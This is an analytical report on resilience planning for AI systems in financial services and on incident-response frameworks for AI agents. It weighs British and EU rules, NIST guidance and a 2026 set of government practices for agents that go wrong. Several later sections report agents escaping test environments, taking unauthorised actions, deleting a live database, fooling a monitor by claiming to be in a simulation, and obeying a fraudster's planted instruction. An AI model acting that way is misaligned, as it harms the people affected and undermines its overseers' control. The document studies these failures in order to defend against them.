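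## Can a service continue without its AI system?

Customers still need the service while an AI system is cleaned and checked, which can take days. A shop can postpone refunds for an afternoon without much harm, but a bank that can't make payments may leave people unable to buy food. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union therefore require firms to plan for losing the systems they depend on. Shelby points out that these rules cover AI as they do any other technology.

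### The rules for financial firms

The main UK rules are in *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook for the firms it supervises. A firm must identify its important business services, such as making payments or paying insurance claims, set an impact tolerance for each one, and map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that support it. The firm must then test whether it could stay within each tolerance during a "severe but plausible" disruption.

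The FCA's glossary defines *impact tolerance* as the maximum tolerable disruption to a service, measured by "a length of time in addition to any other relevant metrics". Further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger the financial system. Financial Reporter's *FCA issues final set of rules to improve operational resilience* describes intolerable harm as harm from which customers cannot easily recover. Most people would soon recover from a card failing for ten minutes, but a tenant evicted over a missed rent payment might not.

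A bank might decide that its customers can go without payments for four hours at most. The FCA wants such tolerances to suit peak demand, so the bank should consider payday when setting this limit. Its tests should include corrupted data, missing key staff and the loss of an outside supplier. The bank must fix the weaknesses it finds, and its board must approve the written records.

According to the FCA, a firm should generally let the deadline set by its tolerance pass if meeting it would increase the risk of harm to clients. A bank therefore cannot use the deadline to justify leaving a compromised AI agent switched on. It may restore a reduced service early if that is better for clients and the financial system than waiting for a full repair.

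The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, follows a similar sequence but gives more detail about computer systems. Some of its requirements do not apply to the smallest firms.

| Step | UK rules | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Important business services | Business functions that rely on IT |
| Set a limit | An impact tolerance for each important service | An analysis of the tolerance for IT disruptions, and recovery targets for each function |
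| Map | People, processes, technology, facilities and information | Critical IT assets, the links between them, and processes that rely on outside suppliers |
| Test | Severe but plausible scenarios, regularly and after major changes | Continuity and recovery plans at least once a year; for some firms, also a simulated attack on live systems at least every three years |

DORA also requires firms to have an exit strategy for suppliers that support critical functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, and its plan must cover a decline in the supplier's service as well as outright failure. This is useful for AI because a supplier's new model may do a particular job worse than the old one.

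System failures and external events were the main causes of the major incidents that firms reported under DORA, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU authorities warn of rising cross-border ICT risks in finance* (2026). Only 10% of the 3,383 incidents in the first annual count were linked to cybersecurity threats. The count doesn't weigh incidents by severity, but it supports planning to keep the service running rather than planning around a particular attacker.

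### What regulators have added about AI

In May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It is mostly about criminals using AI to attack financial firms. The authorities say that current models can already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled practitioner. They want firms to fix weaknesses sooner, manage the risks from suppliers and recover quickly. The statement contains little guidance for a bank whose own AI stops working, and the authorities say they do not intend it to introduce new expectations.

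*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a July statement from the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's financial regulators, is more useful on that point. The regulators warn that firms often plan for the failure of a single system, while an attacker with AI might exploit weaknesses in several at once. They suggest testing for several failures together and protecting backups from the risks that threaten the main systems. These are also suggestions, not new requirements.

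### The AI Resilience Framework

Shelby thinks many firms have not yet applied the resilience rules to their AI. One team checks whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented, and another plans for disruptions, but the two rarely share a register. A model can therefore pass all of the first team's checks and become the only way to run an important service before the second team knows about it.

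Shelby's AI Resilience Framework is meant to close this gap in five steps:

1. List the AI that each important service relies on, including AI inside products the firm has bought.
2. Classify each item by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it.
3. Extend impact tolerances to cover wrong answers as well as outages.
4. Maintain a fallback and practise using it.
5. Add up the firm's dependence on each AI supplier across all its services.

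For the second step, Shelby calls an AI component *substitutable* if another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort and time. It is *degradable* if the service could go back to a reduced or non-AI method within its impact tolerance, and *irreducible* if there is no workable fallback. Combining these classes with high or low criticality gives four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the firm should do |
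|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, get assurances from the supplier, plan an exit and try to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, in case a critical service comes to depend on it |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

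The third step is needed because a model that degrades silently, like Shelby's credit-scoring model, would never breach a tolerance measured only in hours. UK firms can deal with this under existing rules, because the FCA's definition allows "other relevant metrics" alongside time.

### A bank that scrapped its old rules

One of Shelby's examples is transaction monitoring, in which software checks payments for signs of crime. A bank replaces its fixed rules, such as flagging any large transfer to a new account, with a machine-learning model and gets rid of the old software. The payments service is critical and the bank has no other way to monitor it, so the model belongs in Tier 1. If the model drifts, it may let criminal payments through or block legitimate ones, even though the service is still running.

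Shelby would have the bank either accept this exposure openly or pay to reduce it, perhaps by maintaining a set of rules as a fallback. Some invented figures show what that might involve.

Suppose the bank checks the correctness tolerance by running 200 known suspicious payments through the model every day. The model normally catches 95% of them, or 190, and the bank treats it as failed if it catches fewer than 170. A model working normally would almost never score that low by chance. If the model's true detection rate fell to 80%, it would fail the test on about 95% of days. However, a test built from past cases can't show whether the model is missing a new kind of fraud.

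The fallback is harder. Suppose the model flags 1,000 payments a day, which keeps 20 analysts fully occupied, and the cruder old rules would flag 5,000. After two days on the old rules, the bank would have 8,000 unreviewed payments. Once the model was running again, its ordinary alerts would take up all the analysts' time, so they could never clear the backlog without help. To reach Tier 2, the bank would need the old software and either extra trained analysts at short notice or a reliable way to pick out the alerts that matter most.

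Shelby's framework is sensible, but Shelby does not test whether firms that use it recover better. The tiers also rest on judgement, so two banks could put the same model in different tiers. Shelby suggests that later work could replace the three classes with a score for the time and effort needed to replace a component.

### When is a manual fallback real?

Many firms say they would rely on human oversight if their AI failed. Shelby accepts this only if staff can still do the work without the AI and practise it often enough. Otherwise, Shelby considers the fallback "fictional" and the AI irreducible, regardless of how the firm's register classifies it.

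The manual process also has to be fast enough. Suppose the refund shop receives 100 requests an hour, and its clerks can answer 40 an hour without the agent. After one hour, 60 requests are waiting, so the next customer will wait an hour and a half. After five hours and 20 minutes, new customers face a wait of a full eight-hour working day.

If the shop's impact tolerance is one working day, the clerks can cover a short outage but not the three days it took to restore the agent to a trusted state. In the week after Christmas, with 200 requests an hour, they would reach that limit in two hours. The shop would need more clerks or a rule that urgent refunds come first.

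Some tasks happen too fast for a person to take over. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds. The backup for such a task has to be automatic, with safety limits built in beforehand. For slower decisions, they recommend investing in simulation training, exercises and operator experience, because stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis. They base this on earlier crisis research and have not tested how well operators take over from an AI.

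### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

A fallback helps only once somebody starts using it, which often depends on a person noticing that the AI's answers have got worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reanalyses five public studies of people working with AI advice, with 1,074 participants in total.

In the chess study, 100 people each chose moves in 30 positions with an AI's help. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th position. The study measured each group's performance as a share of its earlier level and reported the largest loss and the average share retained.

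Before the change, this group chose a good move 69.6% of the time. The figure fell to 20.8% over the next five positions, about what they would have scored by copying every suggestion, and recovered to 32.8% over the last five. The largest loss was 70% of their earlier performance, and on average they kept 38.5% of it. Only four of the 48 players whose starting scores were high enough for individual comparison got back to 90% of those scores. The moves players chose before seeing the advice showed no similar drop in quality, so they had not become worse at chess.

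In three other studies, the AI's advice was wrong in individual cases. The reanalysis compares people's answers to those cases before and after they saw the advice.

| Task | Participants | Correct before the wrong advice | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

Most of the trip planners' errors were already in the "before" column. Without that column, it would look as if the AI had badly misled the planners.

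The dermatology participants had 15.5 years of experience on average, and they lost less than the people judging art. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for art. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for art. They may therefore have resisted bad advice partly because they resisted advice in general. In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

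In the fifth study, 249 people solved logic problems, and some took a tutorial. The tutorial helped those who had misjudged their own performance to judge it more accurately, but they did no better when the AI gave wrong advice. A company that relies on staff to catch errors should therefore test whether they do, even if they are trained and confident. It also needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious, such as the bank's 200 known payments.

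These experiments were short and always gave people an AI to consult, so they can't show whether someone who has supervised an AI for a year could still do the job alone. The shop could find out by having each clerk handle some refunds every week without the agent, and comparing their speed and accuracy with records from before the shop started using it.

### Why two AI suppliers may fail together

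A second AI model from another supplier could be a faster fallback than people, as long as the two models don't fail at the same time. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime has a cause that takes down both, they will be down together for about nine and a half hours a year.

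Two AI suppliers can fail for the same reason. They may rent computers from the same cloud provider, and Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that an hours-long Google Cloud outage in October 2026 and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November hit financial firms. They may also answer to the same government. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, a committee of British MPs cited US restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, followed by limits on access to OpenAI's. A British bank that kept one company's newest model as a backup for the other's would have been exposed to US government decisions on both.

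A supplier might also switch off a service as a precaution. UK Finance, an industry body, warns that this could disrupt many firms at once, just as a compromise could. If they all turned to the same alternative, they might overload it.

A firm can reduce these risks but may struggle to remove them. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' concern that suppliers often change their products at short notice and that firms have little control over this. In June, the consortium heard from a workshop that there were few alternatives for models and computing power, according to the Bank of England. The workshop's evidence included a survey of the members' professional network, so it may not represent the whole industry.

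DORA requires firms to consider whether a new contract would tie them to a supplier that is hard to replace, or to several closely connected ones. Shelby's fifth step has a similar purpose. In one example, a single AI company supplies a firm's customer-service assistant, its internal office tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. The firm might be able to tolerate losing any one of these, but if the supplier failed, it would lose all three on the same day.

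Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between the firm's applications and the model, so the firm can change suppliers without rebuilding everything. The firm should still try the second model on real cases in advance, since instructions written for one model may not work as well with another.

Britain's critical third parties regime exists because no single firm can see how many others depend on the same supplier. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four companies under the regime. Oversight began on 13 July 2026. The UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that regulators can gather information from these companies, assess their resilience and make rules for them, but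 only for services they provide to the financial sector. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

The EU has a comparable list of 19 companies under DORA. Reuters reports that, as of 2 December 2026, the list included no specialist AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though officials expect to add one. Until then, regulators can examine the cloud services that many AI models run on, but have less direct influence over how an AI company changes or withdraws a model.

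### Does a fallback cancel the savings from AI?

Keeping people who can do an AI's work costs money, and a firm may have bought the AI to save that money. Shelby describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a staffed contact centre as the fallback. The firm will be tempted to shrink the contact centre until it can no longer handle the load. This would move the assistant from Tier 2 towards Tier 1 without any change to the software.

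Shelby gives no costs for this example, but a rough calculation shows the objection is serious. Suppose a contact centre spends £4m a year on 100 staff, and an assistant costing £1m a year does the work of 80 of them. The firm saves £2.2m a year. If it needs 40 people to provide a minimum service during an outage, it must keep 20 more than it uses on a normal day. Those 20 cost £800,000 a year, over a third of the saving. With ten hours of outages a year, they would have to prevent £80,000 of losses an hour to pay for themselves.

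For many services, extra staff wouldn't be worth their wages, and the firm would be right to do without them. A shop, for example, can put up a notice that refunds will be late. The case for doing without them is weaker for a bank's payments, because customers would bear much of the harm. UK firms have to set impact tolerances by the harm to clients and the financial system, so a bank can't set a looser one just to save on wages. If it can't stay within its tolerance without the extra staff, their wages are part of the cost of using AI, and the bank saves less than £2.2m.

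The firm can make the fallback cheaper by giving the extra staff useful work. They could answer a random sample of customers' questions without seeing the assistant's replies, which would keep them in practice and show whether the assistant was getting worse. If this replaced checks the firm would otherwise pay for, and took up half their time, the net cost of the fallback would fall to £400,000. The firm could also train people in other departments to help during an outage, as long as the same outage wouldn't keep them busy with their own work.

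## What do current risk frameworks ask about behaviour after failure?

Most of the safeguards that researchers have published for AI agents are preventive, but AI risk frameworks also cover what happens after a failure. NIST has asked organisations to prepare for AI failures since 2023, and some recent government guidance is mainly about what to do once an incident has begun. The frameworks give much less detail on how far a service may decline, how long it may take to recover, and who has to prove that these limits are met.

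### Recovery in NIST's frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. It lists outcomes for organisations to achieve, grouped under the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Five of these outcomes deal directly with failure.

| Outcome | What the organisation should do | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.6 | Show that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely | The agent stops and asks a clerk when it can't verify an order |
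| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Staff test what happens after a fraudulent email and write down the results |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Follow procedures to respond to and recover from a risk that nobody knew about | The plan also works for a kind of fraud the shop has never seen |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Give someone the means and the responsibility to override or switch off a system that misbehaves | A named clerk can turn the agent off |
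| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitor the system after release, with plans for appeals, incident response and recovery | Customers can appeal if the agent refuses them |

MEASURE 2.6 also lists response times among the things to measure, and GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency plans in case high-risk data or AI from a supplier fails. The framework therefore covers responses to failure as well as prevention.

However, each outcome is only a sentence or two long, and organisations decide for themselves how to meet it. The shop could claim to meet MEASURE 2.7 with a report on how many fraudulent emails fooled the agent, even if it had never practised a restoration. NIST's companion playbook suggests tracking downtime and incident response times, but organisations can ignore the suggestion.

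NIST also leaves each organisation to choose its own risk tolerance, which is less specific than an impact tolerance. A shop might accept a "low" risk of fraud without deciding how many days its customers can wait for their money.

NIST is preparing a second, more detailed framework, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), usually called the Cyber AI Profile. It adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and covers attacks on AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and attacks that criminals carry out with AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. The profile was still a draft in August 2026, when Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) published their *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*.

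The profile follows the structure of the general framework, which has six functions, including Respond and Recover. Under the general framework, an organisation should know which services outsiders depend on, contain incidents, and check its backups before using them. It should also check restored systems before declaring operations back to normal.

These outcomes come close to what a resilience analyst would look for, but NIST wrote them for computer systems in general. Checking a restored database mostly means confirming that nobody has altered the data. An organisation that restores an AI model also needs to check how the model behaves, in case the saved copy already had a backdoor.

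### A legal duty to be resilient

Of these frameworks, only the European Union's AI Act has the force of law. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the credit-scoring model in Shelby's example would.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Developers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. The Act includes these measures under "robustness", so it uses the word more broadly than engineers who apply it only to systems that don't need to recover.

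Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Only the first of these is purely about prevention. The article also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops. For instance, a credit-scoring model might reject a group of applicants, receive no data on whether they would have repaid, and become more confident in rejecting them.

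The 2026 Singapore Consensus notes that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to be able to stop a high-risk system and override or reverse its output (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for some other incidents, such as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

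Compliance with the duty to be "as resilient as possible" is hard to check. A bank's supplier could argue that a three-week recovery was the best it could manage, and Article 15 gives no figure to compare that with. The article requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so later standards may be more precise.

Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. On that timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. Once it does, a company that breaks it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large firms.

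### Advice for AI agents

NIST's framework and the AI Act predate the spread of AI agents. Two documents from 2026 cover agents directly, with more emphasis on undoing what a system has done.

The first is the Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. Bengio and colleagues have now added a fourth area, society's resilience, because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is insufficient. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many of those incidents. If so, the case for resilience rests partly on companies' failure to use the methods they already have.

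A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The fifth, *adversarial resilience*, is an agent's capacity to "withstand, detect, and recover from adversarial exploitation". Most of the practical advice under this principle is about finding weaknesses, for example by red teaming the agent and scanning its tools. One recommendation, that companies deploying agents should simulate the compromise of connected tools, is closer to assumed-compromise testing. But this advice doesn't explain how to recover, even though the definition includes recovery.

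The advice on recovery comes under two other principles. *Runtime assurance* means checking that a deployed agent still has the properties it had when it was approved. Developers should build in checkpoints of the agent's memory that allow rollback, and an independent monitor should watch for drift. *Interruptibility* means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent can't interfere with the controls. Whoever runs the agent's environment should also undo the agent's changes to it when necessary, because stopping the agent does not reverse them.

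Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which provides intermediate steps between letting an agent run and shutting it down. In the refund shop, staff might first limit the agent to ten payments an hour, then cut off its access to customers' addresses, and turn it off only if the trouble continued. Some refunds would still go through, but a thief could take £2,000 an hour if all ten payments were fraudulent and worth £200 each.

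The second document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published in May 2026 with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

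One of their scenarios resembles the refund shop. A company's customer-support agent uses a scheduling tool from another supplier, and an attacker compromises the tool. The agent's permissions were checked only when it started, so it can still use sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, the attacker acts under a trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and the company takes longer to notice the attack.

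The agencies' advice covers both stages of such an attack. To limit the damage, companies should isolate high-risk agents from one another, keep agents from writing to their own logs, and automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves oddly. To recover, they should keep earlier versions and be able to return to behaviour known to be good. Companies should also sort an agent's possible actions by how much harm each could do, how likely that harm is, and whether anyone could reverse it. A person should approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. If PocketOS and its suppliers had enforced such a rule in April, the coding agent could not have deleted the live database on its own.

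The guidance also says companies should test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and that red teams should consider *chaos testing*, a form of fault injection.

The agencies want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but also to keep working partially when some functions fail. These aims can conflict. If the refund agent loses its connection to the order database, stopping protects the shop's money, while continuing protects customers who are waiting for refunds. To resolve the conflict, the shop must decide which function matters most and how much of it must keep working, but the agencies don't tell it to do this in their guidance.

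### Incidents that start with the agent

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and NIST issued guidance on agents that go wrong by themselves. Their document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the agencies' term for AI.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
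| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The last six of the ten practices concern what happens after somebody has noticed a problem. Even when advising on preparation, the agencies tell organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their security, and to run drills for response and recovery.

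Several practices address weaknesses that appeared in the summer's incidents. National Law Review reports that organisations should treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors missed a break-in because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Organisations should also place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. After an incident, they should pause similar agents and check whether the same controls failed there. They should have key facts verified by people and by models from a different family.

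The agencies define a *near-miss* as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They ask organisations to report these voluntarily as well. If companies did so, the public record, which mostly lacks near-misses, would include more of them.

The definition of a control incident covers only "uninstructed" breaches of the operator's controls, so it excludes the refund agent that obeys a fraudster's email and an agent acting on a deliberately planted backdoor. NIST, NSA and CISA add that control incidents need not involve hacking. An agent could cause one by moving a robot arm without authorisation, contacting an outsider or making an unauthorised payment.

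The agencies describe control incidents inconsistently. In its press release, NSA (2026) says that they occur when agents take significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". By that description, the obedient refund agent would count, since the shop never intended to pay a fraudster. An agent that broke out of its test environment without affecting anything outside might not count, although it would under the formal definition. Companies reporting incidents should use the formal definition, because their numbers would not be comparable if they relied on different versions.

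The practices are also aimed at a narrower group than the definition covers. An agent in ordinary use can take an uninstructed action, so the deletion at PocketOS could qualify. But the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. In its press release, however, the NSA encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

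### Why the scope is so narrow

The agencies' choice of scope reflects how NIST has divided its work. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering two-part guidance, on cyberattacks and on misuse and malfunction, and planned a separate document on highly capable agents that go beyond their task during training and testing. The October practices cover that third topic. A prompt injection belongs in the guidance on cyberattacks because an attacker caused it.

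Several companies' models had escaped from test environments over the summer, which probably influenced the choice as well. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's AI centre drew on its own experience of testing frontier models, and that the practices could later expand.

An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that this approach leaves out most of the organisations at risk. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing. About half reached outside parties, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time. Tens of thousands of companies use the most advanced agents, which only a handful of labs build.

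The article also identifies a gap in the agencies' list of what organisations should monitor. The list includes the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. A shop that rents its agent can monitor those accounts most easily, because it has its own logs from the mailbox and the bank, while the software company holds the record of the agent's reasoning. The executive recommends learning what each agent account normally does and raising an alert when that changes. Deployers should also make sure their contracts require suppliers to tell them about incidents.

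Mitiga has a commercial interest in this, but most of the criticism is fair. The practices do help victims in some ways. For example, a lab should notify every organisation whose systems its agents compromised, including those that were only a route to another target, and give their responders timelines and transcripts. It should also set up a way for outsiders to report problems. But the practices include little advice on how a victim such as Hugging Face should manage its own recovery.

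Existing guidance on cyberattacks still applies to prompt injection, which limits the harm of excluding it. But responders often don't know the cause of an incident at first. When the clerks discover the false refunds on Wednesday morning, they can't tell whether a fraudster planted an instruction or the agent started approving doubtful claims by itself. They have to freeze payments and save the logs in either case, so the shop needs one plan for the first few hours, even if it later classifies the incident by cause.

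Two of the three agencies behind the October document had already helped write the May guidance, which suits an ordinary deployer better. National Law Review overlooks that guidance when it calls the October document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents.

### Gaps that NIST plans to fill

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) introduces Internal Report 8621, which was published on 2 November and presents the findings of a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents. More than 400 people attended the workshop. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it is much broader in scope than the October practices.

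Participants identified problems with detection as well as with containing an agent that works through many services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that ordinary security tools, which watch networks, computers and user accounts, may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Participants wanted records of what happens while a model is reasoning and acting, but these may contain customers' private information, so keeping them for investigators creates a privacy risk.

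Responsibility is another gap, because the refund shop might depend on a model developer, a cloud provider and the company that sells the agent, each of which holds part of the evidence or controls part of the repair. Participants called for contracts that include audit rights, incident notification and commitments to preserve evidence. The shop would need to negotiate these terms before an incident, since it has little leverage over a supplier once the agent is paying a fraudster.

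Participants also warned that attacks and agent failures may happen faster than people can react, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

NIST intends to address many of these problems by revising Special Publication 800-61, its main guide to incident response. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the guide as meant for every organisation's response team, but dealing with cybersecurity incidents. It would not cover a refund agent that misread receipts and overpaid honest customers, but the possible second part on misuse and malfunction would.

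The agency is also considering changes to its guides on keeping logs and sharing information, and plans exercises to find further gaps. It has set no deadlines. The current incident response guide came out in 2025, thirteen years after the previous one, so organisations would be unwise to wait for the revision.

Japan AISI proposes assessing how well people can observe and contain a system, because it considers existing incident response frameworks inadequate when nobody can observe the reasons for an AI's decisions or control its abnormal behaviour. It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. For example, a shop that couldn't trace which refunds the false approval had affected would have to stop all refunds.

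### The frameworks compared

The table covers the six frameworks that set out what organisations should do. It omits Internal Report 8621, which records findings and plans. The entries for the Cyber AI Profile reflect the general Cybersecurity Framework on which NIST is building it.

| | NIST AI framework | Cyber AI Profile (draft) | EU AI Act | Singapore Consensus | May 2026 guidance | October 2026 practices |
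|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a function to preserve? | Partly: the intended use | Yes: services that outsiders depend on | No | No | No | No |
| Sets a tolerance? | Organisation sets its risk tolerance | Organisation sets its risk tolerance | No | Deployer decides when to step in | No | Organisation sets severity criteria |
| Requires a test under failure? | Partly: show that the system fails safely | Partly: exercises | No | Yes: simulated compromise of tools | Yes: chaos and recovery tests | Yes: drills |
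| Requires containment? | Partly: a way to switch off | Yes | Partly: a way to stop, and control of attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires proof before restart? | No | Yes: checks on restored systems | No | No | No | Yes |
| Covers third parties? | Yes: suppliers and affected communities | Yes: suppliers and dependent users | Partly: reports to authorities | Yes: shared duties | Partly: suppliers | Yes: victims |
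| Binds anyone? | No | No | Yes, from December 2027 | No | No | No |

"Requires" is strictly accurate only for the AI Act, because the other five frameworks in the table are voluntary. The AI Act is also among the least specific about recovery. The most specific guidance on restarting a system safely is in the voluntary October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and it expects their definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. Congress is also considering binding rules. The Vanguard USA reports that one Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. Such a deadline would speed up warnings but would not require a supplier to restore anything.

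Containment is the best covered of the resilience questions, and every framework addresses it at least partly. The question of which function to preserve is covered least. This is odd because the White House's AI Action Plan, a policy behind some of the American work, aims to minimise the impact on "critical services or infrastructure" if AI systems fail (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). The October practices are about regaining control of an agent, and don't include identifying the services that would suffer while the agent was off.

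No framework in the table sets a numerical threshold for lost function, recovery time or remaining harm. The numbers in the AI Act's incident rules are reporting deadlines. The British financial rules make each firm set and test its own impact tolerances, but even they don't impose one figure on every firm.

Without such a figure, organisations can perform very differently after a failure and still meet the same guidance. Suppose two shops each have an off switch, a clean backup, a yearly drill and a checklist for restarting their agents. One restores its refund service in three days, while the other takes three weeks and leaves thousands of customers without their money. Both could truthfully tell an auditor that they had followed the May guidance and the October practices.
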